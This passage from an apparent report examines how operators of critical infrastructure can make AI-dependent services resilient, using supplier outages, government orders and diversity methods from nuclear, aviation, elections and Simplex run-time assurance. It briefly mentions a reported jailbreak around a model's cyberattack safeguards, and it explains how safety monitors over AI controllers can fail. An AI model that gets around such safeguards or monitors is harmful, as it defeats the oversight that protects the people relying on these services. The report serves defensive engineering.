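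Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the concern. This is the company's account in its own defence. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites earlier reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department about the models. Customers had no notice and could not influence the outcome, whoever was right.

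Access came back in stages. By 27 June the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed blocked (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). According to Engadget, this first group consisted of around 100 US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's general products, but Mythos 5 went only to vetted US organizations.

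Neither Anthropic's statement nor Engadget's account of the restoration mentions an interruption to an essential service. Visible damage was likely to be small because Fable 5 was newly launched, so customers had little time to build it into important work, and Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 widely. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could switch to an older one without changing supplier. However, the infrastructure defenders went about two weeks without a tool for finding weaknesses in software. Any harm from that would be hard to detect, because missing a flaw does not cause an immediate outage.

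### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label generally reserved for firms with links to foreign adversaries. According to News Anyway, this was reportedly the first time the government had publicly applied the label to an American company. Anthropic challenged it in two courts. A federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, while a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction that paused it. The underlying suit was still open in early July.

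The June order named two models, so another Anthropic model was an adequate substitute. The March label applied to the whole company, so an office that used any of its models had to consider replacing all of them, and had to decide while the courts disagreed. The office might pay to switch at once and then have a judge make the change unnecessary, or it might wait and have to switch in a hurry.

To replace a model, staff have to find another that they may use with the same data, sign a new contract, connect the model to their tools, rewrite their instructions for it and repeat their tests. An infrastructure operator can do most of this before any dispute starts, and can rehearse the switch to find out how long it takes. Otherwise, it cannot know whether a notice period of, for example, thirty days is long enough.

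The two disputes also show that one government can treat a supplier as both a threat and a necessity at the same time. Three months after the Pentagon's label, the Commerce Department let infrastructure defenders return to Anthropic's most restricted model before the general public could use Fable 5 again. An operator may therefore guess wrong if it predicts government action from whether a supplier seems to be in favour.

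### The outages of 3 September

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for some users at the same time. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. The times in the table are in Pacific time and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), and copies of the companies' status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

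| Service | First sign of trouble | End | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:26 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:00 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error, fixed at about 8:17 a.m., before the last errors ended |

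The problems with Claude and Grok probably shared a cause. They appeared within four minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that use its computers. Anthropic uses them too. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, it signed an agreement in May to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis whose chips belong to SpaceXAI. A customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude might therefore have lost both to a single fault in Memphis, even though the models come from competing developers.

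The link remains unconfirmed. SpaceXAI did not name the partners or explain what went wrong in Memphis, and Anthropic did not publicly connect its infrastructure issue to that outage. If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, so a shared fault would have to involve something both sets of machines need, such as power or a network connection. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies whose infrastructure Anthropic also relies on. Having these other sources could explain why Anthropic's status page described elevated errors and not a complete loss of service, but the fault could equally have been somewhere else.

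OpenAI's failure started more than an hour later, and no public information links it to Memphis. ITPro reports a theory from users on X that people who had lost Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* also describes this as possible, and adds that automatic retries may have increased the load. A program that retries each failed request three times sends four requests instead of one.

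The delay fits this theory, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. Both explanations could be true, because OpenAI's outage of 14 July was a routing mistake that overloaded part of its capacity. A surge of new users could turn a harmless routing fault into a serious one. Comparing OpenAI's traffic between 6:30 and 7:43 that morning with traffic on an ordinary Thursday would show whether this happened. Without those figures, the overload theory is only a reasonable guess.

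Coincidence is also more plausible than it may look. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has three outages a month, as it did in July at a minimum, and that each lasts three hours. A three-hour outage at another supplier will overlap with one of them if OpenAI's starts at any time in a six-hour span, from three hours before the other outage begins until it ends. A month of 31 days has 744 hours, so the expected number of overlaps is:

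3 × 6 / 744 ≈ 0.024

About one outage in forty at another supplier would therefore overlap with one at OpenAI by chance. If the other suppliers had two separate outages a month between them, this would happen roughly once every 20 months. Chance overlaps would be more frequent if outages cluster in working hours, as they may, because engineers make changes and demand is high then. The evidence best supports a probable common cause for the Claude and Grok outages and a separate fault at OpenAI, which extra users may have made worse.

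Several of Anthropic's models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, failed together that morning. Switching to another Anthropic model had worked in June but would have been much less reliable in September.

### Clouds and jurisdictions behind two suppliers

A second supplier protects against faults and decisions that affect only the first, such as OpenAI's faulty update on 25 July or an order that names one company's models. It is hard to tell from a contract what else the two share. The best official figures come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Outside companies supplied a third of the AI uses in the survey, up from 17% in 2022.

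These percentages measure how often firms named a supplier, not how much work each supplier did, and they cover one industry in one country. They also separate the cloud market from the model market, although models run on clouds. A bank that chooses two model developers may find that both serve it from the same cloud region. The Memphis lease is a newer version of this problem, in which one developer rents computers from a direct competitor. An operator can ask each supplier which data centres would handle its requests, but the answer may change as suppliers sign new leases.

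Jurisdiction is harder to diversify. Anthropic argued that if the government applied its June standard to the whole industry, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every frontier developer. Anthropic has an interest in making that prediction, but two American suppliers are clearly subject to the same Commerce Department. A British water company would be especially exposed to an order like the one in June, because most of its staff would be foreign nationals wherever the servers were. An American utility could also lose access for some of its engineers. An operator that keeps a model's weights on its own computers avoids a remote shutdown, but it has to maintain the equipment and may get a less capable model.

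### Spare capacity and preparation

A second supplier is also useless if it has no room. Suppose n suppliers of equal size each run at a share u of their capacity. If one fails and its users spread evenly over the rest, each survivor runs at:

u × n / (n − 1)

If three equally sized AI suppliers each ran at 80% of capacity and one failed, the other two would each need 120% of their capacity to serve everyone. They could absorb the extra users only if all three normally ran at two-thirds of capacity or less. If two of the three failed, as Claude and Grok did on 3 September, the third could serve everyone only if all three normally ran at one-third of capacity or less.

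AI companies have not had much spare capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic limited even paying customers at busy times before it leased Colossus 1, and that Anthropic said it needed the entire data centre just to improve service for its existing users. Anthropic could hardly have taken on a rival's customers in the spring, when it was rationing its own. New data centres will add capacity, but suppliers have a commercial reason to fill them.

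The calculation assumes that every user switches to another supplier. A single power company moving its control-room assistant would add almost nothing to a large supplier's load, but it would be switching in the same hour as everyone else and would face the same limits. An ordinary account would give it no priority over other customers. The company could pay in advance for reserved capacity, but the contract would have to guarantee that capacity even when many customers switch at once.

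An operator's own software can also make the operator dependent on one model. Developers adjust their prompts, the written instructions given to a model, until a particular model responds well. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts, leave out a field that the next program expects, or refuse a request that the first model accepted. If nobody has tested the second model with the operator's prompts and tools, switching to it during an emergency may introduce an error.

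The obvious remedy is to use both models regularly, just as Geer wanted analog options to be continuously exercised. An operator could send a small share of routine work to the second supplier every day and compare the results. This costs money, and the operator would have to update two sets of prompts as the suppliers change their models. Using one set of prompts for both models would be cheaper, but a mistake in the instructions would then affect both.

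## How regulated industries test whether a backup is independent

An operator with a second supplier, reserved capacity and tested prompts still has to show that the backup would work in the situation that stopped the primary. Engineers in a few fields have had to give this kind of proof for decades. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes diversity as a protection against uncertainty and says engineers use more of it when a failure would have worse consequences, as in aircraft control and nuclear plant protection.

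### What a nuclear plant has to show

A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling when measurements leave their safe limits. It typically has four redundant channels. When these were analog, engineers could usually assume that a failure shared by the channels would come from a slow process such as corrosion, according to Preckshot's 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303). That assumption doesn't hold for software, because four copies of one program can fail at the same moment.

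US regulations had already required some diversity. General Design Criterion 22 requires designers of protection systems to use different functions, components or principles of operation "to the extent practical". The stricter Criterion 26 requires two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, with different design principles, and one must use control rods. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) describes how its staff judge whether a digital system meets such requirements. An applicant may use another method but must justify it.

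In Preckshot's analysis, an engineer first divides the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part, such as a computer or a local network, whose internal failures will not spread to other equipment. The engineer assumes that the same block fails in every channel at once and produces the most harmful credible outputs, then works out what would happen to the plant during each event in its safety analysis, such as a loss of outside power. The engineer repeats this for every other block.

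This method doesn't require anyone to find the bug or estimate how likely it is. Preckshot considers it impossible to list every software error, so he treats a failed computer's output as unpredictable whatever its inputs. An engineer could treat an AI model the same way, by assuming it recommends something plausible and dangerous and then checking what else would prevent the damage.

To pass the analysis, a plant must show that any release of radiation would not exceed 10% of the regulatory dose guideline if the shared failure coincides with an event that operators expect during the plant's life, or the full guideline if it coincides with a rarer accident. Plants that would exceed these limits have usually added a second means of protection that is unlikely to suffer the same failure.

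Preckshot divides diversity into six kinds and ranks the ways of achieving each by effectiveness. The table gives the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked way for each kind.

| Kind of diversity | Most effective | Least effective |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | A different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers | Different versions of one design |
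| Function | A different physical mechanism, such as control rods and boron | A different response time |
| People | A different company | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities, measured through different physical effects | The same quantity, measured by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | A different programming language |

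The equipment ranking is useful for anyone buying AI from two companies. Preckshot ranks two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers. He notes that two suppliers may buy the same circuit board from a third company and sell it under their own names. Programming language ranks last because modern languages offer much the same features. This agrees with the later experiments on AI-written programs, in which changing the language made little difference.

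An applicant has to argue from a combination of these differences. Preckshot would readily accept an analog system as diverse from a digital one. For two digital systems, he would want different computers from different manufacturers, plus some difference in software or in both function and signals. If the same developer built both systems on similar equipment, Preckshot would probably want different software and either different functions or different signals. He also warns that diversity is separate from quality, since a company with no nuclear experience may add diversity but also make basic mistakes.

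*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010) presents a way to score how diverse a system is. The NRC says that nobody has benchmarked this score and that applicants should not rely on it alone. After decades of practice, the field still depends on documented argument and has no accepted numerical measure of independence.

Diversity also gives no protection if the two systems depend on each other. Preckshot assumes that diverse parts will fail together if they are not independent. He is sceptical of claims that an operating system keeps two programs on one computer separate, since that depends on the operating system working correctly. The NRC applies the same reasoning when an applicant claims that diversity inside a digital system rules out a shared failure. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function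 alone. The parts must not share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could defeat the function, and they must not share engineering or maintenance tools that could affect them all. Staff must also test each part periodically.

The condition about maintenance tools would cover the earlier case in which one AI model writes patches for both the primary and its backup.

Manual action can serve as the diverse means, but the applicant must show that operators can perform it reliably in the time available. The manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the shared failure could disable. Otherwise, an operator might press a button that only sends a request to the failed computer. The displays operators use to decide when to act must also be diverse.

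The guidance also allows an applicant to avoid the need for diversity by testing every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the system's logic. A device with 20 on/off inputs has about a million combinations, even before counting the different orders in which they can occur, so this option suits only very simple devices and would be impossible for a language model.

Engineers have to consider unwanted actions as well as failures to act. The NRC gives the example of a fault that starts only part of the emergency cooling while the display shows that all of it has started. Operators may take longer to notice and correct this than a system that sends no signal at all. The equivalent in an AI-run service would be a primary system that fails but still appears to work, so nobody switches to the backup.

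The depth of the analysis depends on how serious a failure would be. The system that shuts down the reactor needs more rigorous study than the cooling unit for the control room, because staff have other ways to manage the room's temperature. But if engineers connect a minor system to a more important one, they must assess it to the same standard as the more important one. A maintenance chatbot linked to control equipment would no longer count as low-risk under such a rule.

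### Why the US regulator widened its policy

The NRC's 1993 policy required applicants to provide a diverse means whenever a shared failure could disable a safety function. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), then the agency's chief staff official, asked the commissioners to relax this requirement for the most important digital systems. He argued that digital design and methods for calculating plant risk had matured. He proposed that an applicant could instead show that a shared failure would add little risk, or that other measures were adequate. The plant might then not need a second automatic system.

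The difficulty is that nobody can confidently say how often a digital common-cause failure will happen. Dorman acknowledged this and proposed bounding calculations, which replace the unknown probability with a deliberately pessimistic one. Suppose an event that needs the digital system happens once in 10,000 years, and separate equipment would prevent reactor damage 99% of the time. Even if the digital system always failed, damage would occur with this frequency:

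1/10,000 × 1 × 0.01 = one in a million per year

An applicant could use such a result to argue that the shared failure adds little risk. But Dorman said that for the most important systems, the staff could not approve a quantitative argument that good design had made the failure less likely, because they did not have the experience to check one. The same distinction would make sense for AI, because a supplier's claim that its model rarely fails is much harder to check than a calculation that assumes it has failed.

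The NRC's commissioners approved the request with edits in May 2023 and gave the staff a year to complete the guidance. If a failure poses a significant risk and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate, the plant must still have a diverse means of protection.

The policy had always required independent displays and manual controls in the main control room for the most critical functions. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, wanted to let applicants use risk calculations here too. Dorman, for the NRC staff, rejected this as impractical, because without those controls operators could not act by hand if the digital system failed. But the commissioners added a sentence allowing a different approach if the plant's design is equally safe, according to the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*.

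This may be reasonable for a small reactor that cools itself without operator action, but Dorman's objection is hard to answer for a plant that needs operators to act. For such a plant, much depends on how the staff judge equal safety.

The rules are still changing. In December 2025, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed a binding requirement that designers of safety systems address common-cause failures, but left the choice of method to guidance. A much broader proposal of 1 July 2026 would let applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria within a licence application, without requesting a separate exemption, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency hopes to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early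 2027.

### Flight computers and the single-failure rule

Aviation combines a ban on single points of failure with a numerical target. Under the US rule for large airliners, 14 CFR 25.1309, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Any combination of failures that could cause one must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration added the explicit wording on single failures in 2024, well after European regulators did.

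A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the target by testing one aircraft system. Engineers instead multiply the failure rates of separate components. Suppose two computers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion, comfortably within the target. But if 1% of each computer's failures come from a cause that disables both (a β of 0.01 in the beta-factor model), the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times too high.

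Engineers carry out a common-mode analysis to check whether they can multiply the failure probabilities. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident, and find every place where it assumes that two failures are independent. They then check each pair for shared causes, including mistakes in requirements, software, manufacturing, installation and maintenance. In two related analyses, they look for equipment that is too close together and for outside events that could damage several systems at once.

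The 1989 accident involving United Airlines Flight 232 shows why physical layout matters. The plane, a DC-10, had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. When the tail engine broke apart, the failure and its debris disabled all three. The systems were separate on a hydraulic diagram, but their pipes ran close together in the tail.

The Airbus A320, a well-known example of dissimilar flight computers, has two computers of one type and three of another, and either type can control the aircraft's pitch. The two types came from different manufacturers, and one used Motorola processors while the other used Intel processors. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel, which run separately written software, and it disconnects itself if the two channels disagree by too much. If all five computers fail, the pilots still have mechanical links to the rudder and the horizontal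 stabilizer.

By Preckshot's standards, this is strong diversity in equipment, software and people. But Airbus set the requirements for both types of computer, so a mistake in them could affect both. All the computers also need correct measurements.

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas Flight 72 twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data units had begun sending brief, false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The other two units were sending correct values, but an algorithm in the flight control software could not handle spikes at certain intervals and acted on the false data. All three primary flight computers used the same algorithm, so switching to another computer would not have removed the flaw.

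### Paper ballots and software independence

Election officials need to know whether a count is correct even if they can't trust the computer that produced it. In 2006, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a test for voting systems called software independence. A system passes if an undetected error or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result.

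The software may still fail, and the election may still need a recount, but people must be able to discover the error from something the software could not alter. Rivest and Wack also defined a stronger version, in which officials can correct the result without rerunning the election. The US Election Assistance Commission included the basic requirement in its national voting system guidelines in 2021 and extended it to hardware, although the guidelines are voluntary unless a state adopts them.

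A hand-marked paper ballot can meet the stronger version. A scanner counts the ballots, and officials then compare a random sample of the paper with the scanner's records. Risk-limiting audits use this comparison to cap the chance that a wrong result will go uncorrected.

Suppose a scanner reports a 55–45 result between two candidates. To reverse the true outcome, it must have switched at least 5% of the ballots, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If officials check n ballots at random, the probability that they miss every switched ballot is at most:

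0.95ⁿ

In a race with a ten-point margin, if 59 randomly sampled ballots all match the scanner's records, there was less than a 5% chance of such a clean sample if the result was wrong. The required sample size barely depends on the size of the electorate, but it grows as the margin shrinks. A one-point margin would need 598 ballots. Real audits use more elaborate formulas that allow for a few discrepancies, and they move to a full hand count if the sample does not support the result.

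The protection depends on the paper accurately recording what the voter wanted. Some polling places use a touchscreen that prints the ballot, so the paper is physically separate from the computer but its contents come from the computer's software. The same software could print a wrong choice and then count it as printed, and an audit would find nothing wrong. Voters are supposed to check the printout, but Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan found in a 2020 study that few do so carefully. They altered one choice on each printed ballot in a mock election, and without prompting, only 6.6% of participants reported the error to a poll worker.

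Officials also have to store the ballots securely and conduct the audit, because the paper record can reveal a wrong count only if someone compares the two.

An AI system that controls equipment could have a similar safeguard. An operator could keep measurements and commands in a record that the AI cannot change, and have staff check a random sample. These checks would help find hidden errors, but they could not maintain service while the errors were being fixed.

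### Two kinds of sensor and two kinds of mathematics

US missile warning relies on two physical effects, an approach that officials call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile. Something that causes an error in the infrared sensors is therefore unlikely to cause the same error in the radars. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, apparently because of sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and Soviet radars later detected nothing.

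Using different kinds of sensor does not protect a system from false data that enters after the sensors. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command displayed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had reached the live system. Staff resolved the alarm by checking directly with the warning sites, none of which had detected a launch. The two kinds of sensor were useful because staff could contact the sites without going through the faulty computers.

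Requiring both kinds to agree reduces false alarms, but losing either one can prevent confirmation of a real attack. A service that uses two AI models faces the same tradeoff. If both must approve an action, one bad recommendation does less harm, but an outage at either supplier stops the service.

NIST applied the idea of diversity to encryption. In 2024 it standardized ML-KEM, a method for setting up secret keys that is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In March 2025, NIST chose a backup, HQC, whose security depends on the difficulty of decoding certain error-correcting codes. A breakthrough in solving lattice problems would therefore not necessarily break HQC. NIST recommends ML-KEM for general use because HQC has larger keys and needs more computing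 power.

Such a breakthrough happened in 2022, when researchers broke SIKE, another candidate for post-quantum encryption, in about an hour on a single processor core. But HQC is independent of ML-KEM only in its mathematics. If a company gets both from the same software library, a bug in that library could expose both. And if the company's software cannot switch between them, it has no backup.

### Four backups for a grid control centre

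The tests from these fields can be combined for AI. Suppose a grid control centre uses an AI model for dispatch, which means deciding every few minutes how much each power station should produce. The model runs in its supplier's data centre. Software at the control centre sends measurements to the model and relays the model's instructions to the power stations.

The centre is considering four backups. The first is a second copy of the model from the same supplier, and the second is a model from a rival company. The third is a rule-based program on the centre's own computers, which chooses the cheapest available power stations that will meet demand without overloading any line. In the fourth, staff choose the output levels and telephone them to the power stations. The table compares each backup with the primary, assuming a typical installation in which all of them operate from the same control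 room.

| Layer | Second copy | Rival's model | Rule-based program | Manual dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Different, unless both have the same base model | None | None |
| Training data | Same | Probably overlaps | None | None |
| Code | Same | Same connecting software | Mostly different, unless one AI tool maintains both | Same display software |
| Update channel | Same | Different for the model only | Same if one server updates all the centre's computers | Same for the displays |
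| Input data | Same | Same | Same | Same, unless staff phone for readings |
| Login system | Same | Same | Same | Same for the displays; none for phones |
| Network | Same | Same at the control centre | No internet needed, but same links to power stations | Separate if the phones have their own lines |
| Power | Same | Same at the control centre | Same at the control centre | Same at the control centre |
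| Staff | Same | Same | Same | Same, but needs more of them |

Hiring a rival supplier changes the model, part of the update channel and possibly some of the training data, but leaves almost everything at the control centre the same. The rule-based program removes the model and its training data but still relies on the same measurements. Even manual dispatch uses the same building power and, if staff look only at their screens, the same data.

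Counting the differences would not show which backup is best, because their value depends on what goes wrong. If c stands for a cause that stops the primary or makes it unsafe, nc for how often that happens, and qc for the probability that the backup fails in the same event, then:

Expected joint failures = sum over all causes of nc × qc

The next table uses invented frequencies for ten years of operation. It assumes that a computer-based backup fails one time in 50 when it has no relevant link to the cause of the primary's failure, while staff fail one time in ten because they have to take over quickly. The rival's model repeats half of the primary's errors, close to the earlier illustration of two correlated models, and fails in a tenth of the primary supplier's outages. The rules and the staff each misjudge a fifth of the situations that the AI misjudges. When measurements are false, every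 automatic backup fails, but staff fail only 30% of the time because they can phone for readings.

| Cause (times in ten years) | Second copy | Rival's model | Rule-based program | Manual dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server breaks down (20) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Supplier's service stops (10) | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Model misjudges an unusual situation (6) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
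| Measurements are false (3) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Login system fails (1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Expected joint failures | 20.4 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

The second copy is a good backup for a broken server but almost worthless for the other causes of failure, so whether it is "independent" depends on the cause. The same is true of manual dispatch, which is the best choice when the login system fails but the worst for a routine breakdown. An epidemic among the staff would be even worse for manual dispatch, while the second copy might keep running.

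The totals for the rules and for manual dispatch are similar, but the two backups fail for different reasons. If the centre tried the rule-based program first and manual dispatch second, the expected number of times that everything failed would drop to about 1.3 in ten years, assuming that the two backups fail independently for a given cause. False measurements would account for 0.9 of those 1.3 failures, so a separate set of meters, which Preckshot would call signal diversity, would help much more than a third model.

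These figures weight every failure equally, although losing dispatch for two minutes after a server fault matters much less than following false measurements for an hour. The frequencies also leave out attacks. An attacker could defeat all three automatic backups by disabling the login system, even if that system rarely fails by accident.

### Disconnecting the primary

The layer table is only as accurate as the operator's knowledge of its own systems. Suppose the rule-based program starts each calculation from a forecast of electricity demand. The design documents may list the forecast only as a file on a server, even if engineers later arranged for the AI model to produce it. The backup would then depend on the primary system without the table showing it. If the AI stopped, the file would still be on the server but would no longer be updated.

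A drill that disconnects the AI would reveal within a few hours that the backup depends on the AI's forecasts. Asking staff to open the backup program would not reveal this, because the AI would keep supplying forecasts. A drill that disconnected the network could have shown Rogers that its engineers would need the network to repair it.

An operator also needs to run the backup in a drill for longer than any stored data, battery or fuel supply will last, or set realistic limits on those supplies during the drill. In the 2023 failure of the UK's flight-planning system, controllers could at first rely on about four hours of stored data. After a one-hour drill, an operator might have concluded that controllers could manage well without the automatic system.

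Disconnecting the primary AI system can itself cause an outage, so the control centre could start with a simulator and then run a live drill on a quiet night, with the AI ready to be reconnected. Later drills could also cut off services that both systems share, such as the login service or the main network. Running some drills without warning on an ordinary shift would test the backup more realistically than a scheduled drill with the most experienced staff, especially if operators have begun to lose their manual skills.

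After ten successful drills in a row, a backup could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 successes in a row, or almost five years of monthly drills. These figures use the same calculation as the ballot audit, and they assume that the drills resemble real emergencies and that their results are independent.

Disconnecting the primary also can't show whether the backup shares its blind spots, because the situation both would misjudge may not arise during the drill. Finding shared blind spots still requires the side-by-side tests on past emergencies described earlier, with some deliberately false measurements added. A drill is better at finding a missing password, an outdated file or a telephone that uses the same network.

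## Manual and simple automatic fallbacks

Before a drill, an operator needs to decide what counts as success. A backup that matches the primary in every respect is often too expensive, so many operators settle for a fallback. A useful specification states which essential part of the service the fallback must keep running, at what level, for how long, and which components it must work without.

Suppose a water company wants to supply its customers for 72 hours without its AI, its central control system or the internet. Its fallback can treat 60% of the normal volume, and its reservoirs hold one day of normal demand. If customers use as much as usual, the 40% shortfall will empty the reservoirs in 24 / 0.4 = 60 hours, 12 hours short of the target. The company would meet the target if customers cut their use by about 7%. It could not have worked this out from knowing only that it can run the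 system manually.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

One automatic fallback is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller, which may be an AI, runs the equipment in normal conditions and a much simpler one takes over if the equipment nears a dangerous state. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed the design for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them while they ran. Simplex belongs to a broader group of methods called run-time assurance.

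The design has three parts. The complex controller performs well but is not guaranteed to be safe. The safe controller does less, but engineers can verify in advance that it keeps the equipment within its limits. A monitor watches the equipment and selects which controller is in charge. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's main flight controller is highly optimized, and a second controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

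*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller only has to keep the equipment safe or make it safe again, not do everything the AI does. The monitor checks the state of the equipment, so it does not have to judge the AI's reasoning. This avoids much of the risk of shared errors between models, as long as neither the monitor nor the safe controller is itself a model similar to the AI.

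The monitor has to switch while the safe controller still has time to act. Suppose an AI runs the pumps that fill a water tank, and the tank overflows at 10 metres. The pumps can raise the level by at most 0.2 metres a minute. The monitor checks the level once a minute, and the safe controller needs four minutes to stop the pumps. The highest safe level for switching is:

10 − 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 9 metres

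If the monitor waited until 9.5 metres, the tank could overflow even though the safe controller did its job perfectly.

Moving vehicles need a more complicated calculation. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that works out every position a vehicle could reach in the near future. If any of these overlaps with an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach, the monitor switches to a controller designed to avoid collisions.

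Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove in advance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some extensively verify the monitor, the switching logic and the safe controller, while others check the backup's plan as the system runs and keep the most recent safe plan ready. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach and proves that it is safe even if both controllers sometimes give unsafe commands. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding. Such a proof depends on an accurate description of how the aircraft move. This approach also requires the run-time check to be independent, because the backup controller may be as hard to verify as the primary.

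### Where automatic switching fails

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* calls the switching logic the key challenge in designing such a system. Engineers have to work it out separately for each use, and it can go out of date. If the water company installs stronger pumps that raise the level by 0.3 metres a minute, the water can rise 1.5 metres in the five minutes after it passes 9 metres, and the tank overflows. Setting the limit at 7 metres would leave a generous margin, but it would waste capacity and interrupt the AI more often. Those interruptions might tempt staff to turn the monitor off.

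The monitor also fails if it reads the same faulty sensor as the AI. If the level gauge reads one metre too low, the water is already at the brim when the monitor reads 9 metres. False data caused a similar problem for three flight computers on Qantas Flight 72. A float switch would still work, because it doesn't use the gauge. The rising water lifts the float, which cuts the power to the pumps.

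Stopping the pumps is a simple safe action, at least for a while, but many services do not have one. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and shutting down a power station protects its equipment but may black out its customers. If an AI recommends which transformers to inspect, a monitor has no physical limit to watch, and the harm from a missed inspection might not appear for months. Simplex is therefore much better suited to AI that controls equipment than to AI that gives advice.

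Designers also have to decide when to return control to the AI. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the safe controller in the traditional design keeps control indefinitely once it has taken over. They propose retraining the neural controller during operation and then switching back to it. Without a method like this, the fallback has to last until staff have found the fault and are satisfied with the repair, which could take days.

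A monitor that is safe at one site can also cause trouble when hundreds of sites use it. Sites with the same limit may all switch at once when they experience the same disturbance, much as the data centres in Virginia did.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The most detailed public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, through which North American electricity companies share threat information.

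The attackers had entered the companies' office networks more than six months earlier through emailed documents containing malicious code. They stole passwords and used them to reach the control systems. On the day of the attack, they took over the operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect parts of the grid. They struck all three companies within 30 minutes. SANS and E-ISAC report that at least 27 substations were disconnected and suspect that the true number is higher. They also report 30 at one company, Kyivoblenergo, so the total must be at least 30.

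The three companies had control software from three different suppliers. This gave them little protection, because the attackers learned how to use each system and gave it ordinary commands rather than exploiting a flaw in the software. Using different software makes such an attack more work, but it cannot stop someone with a valid login.

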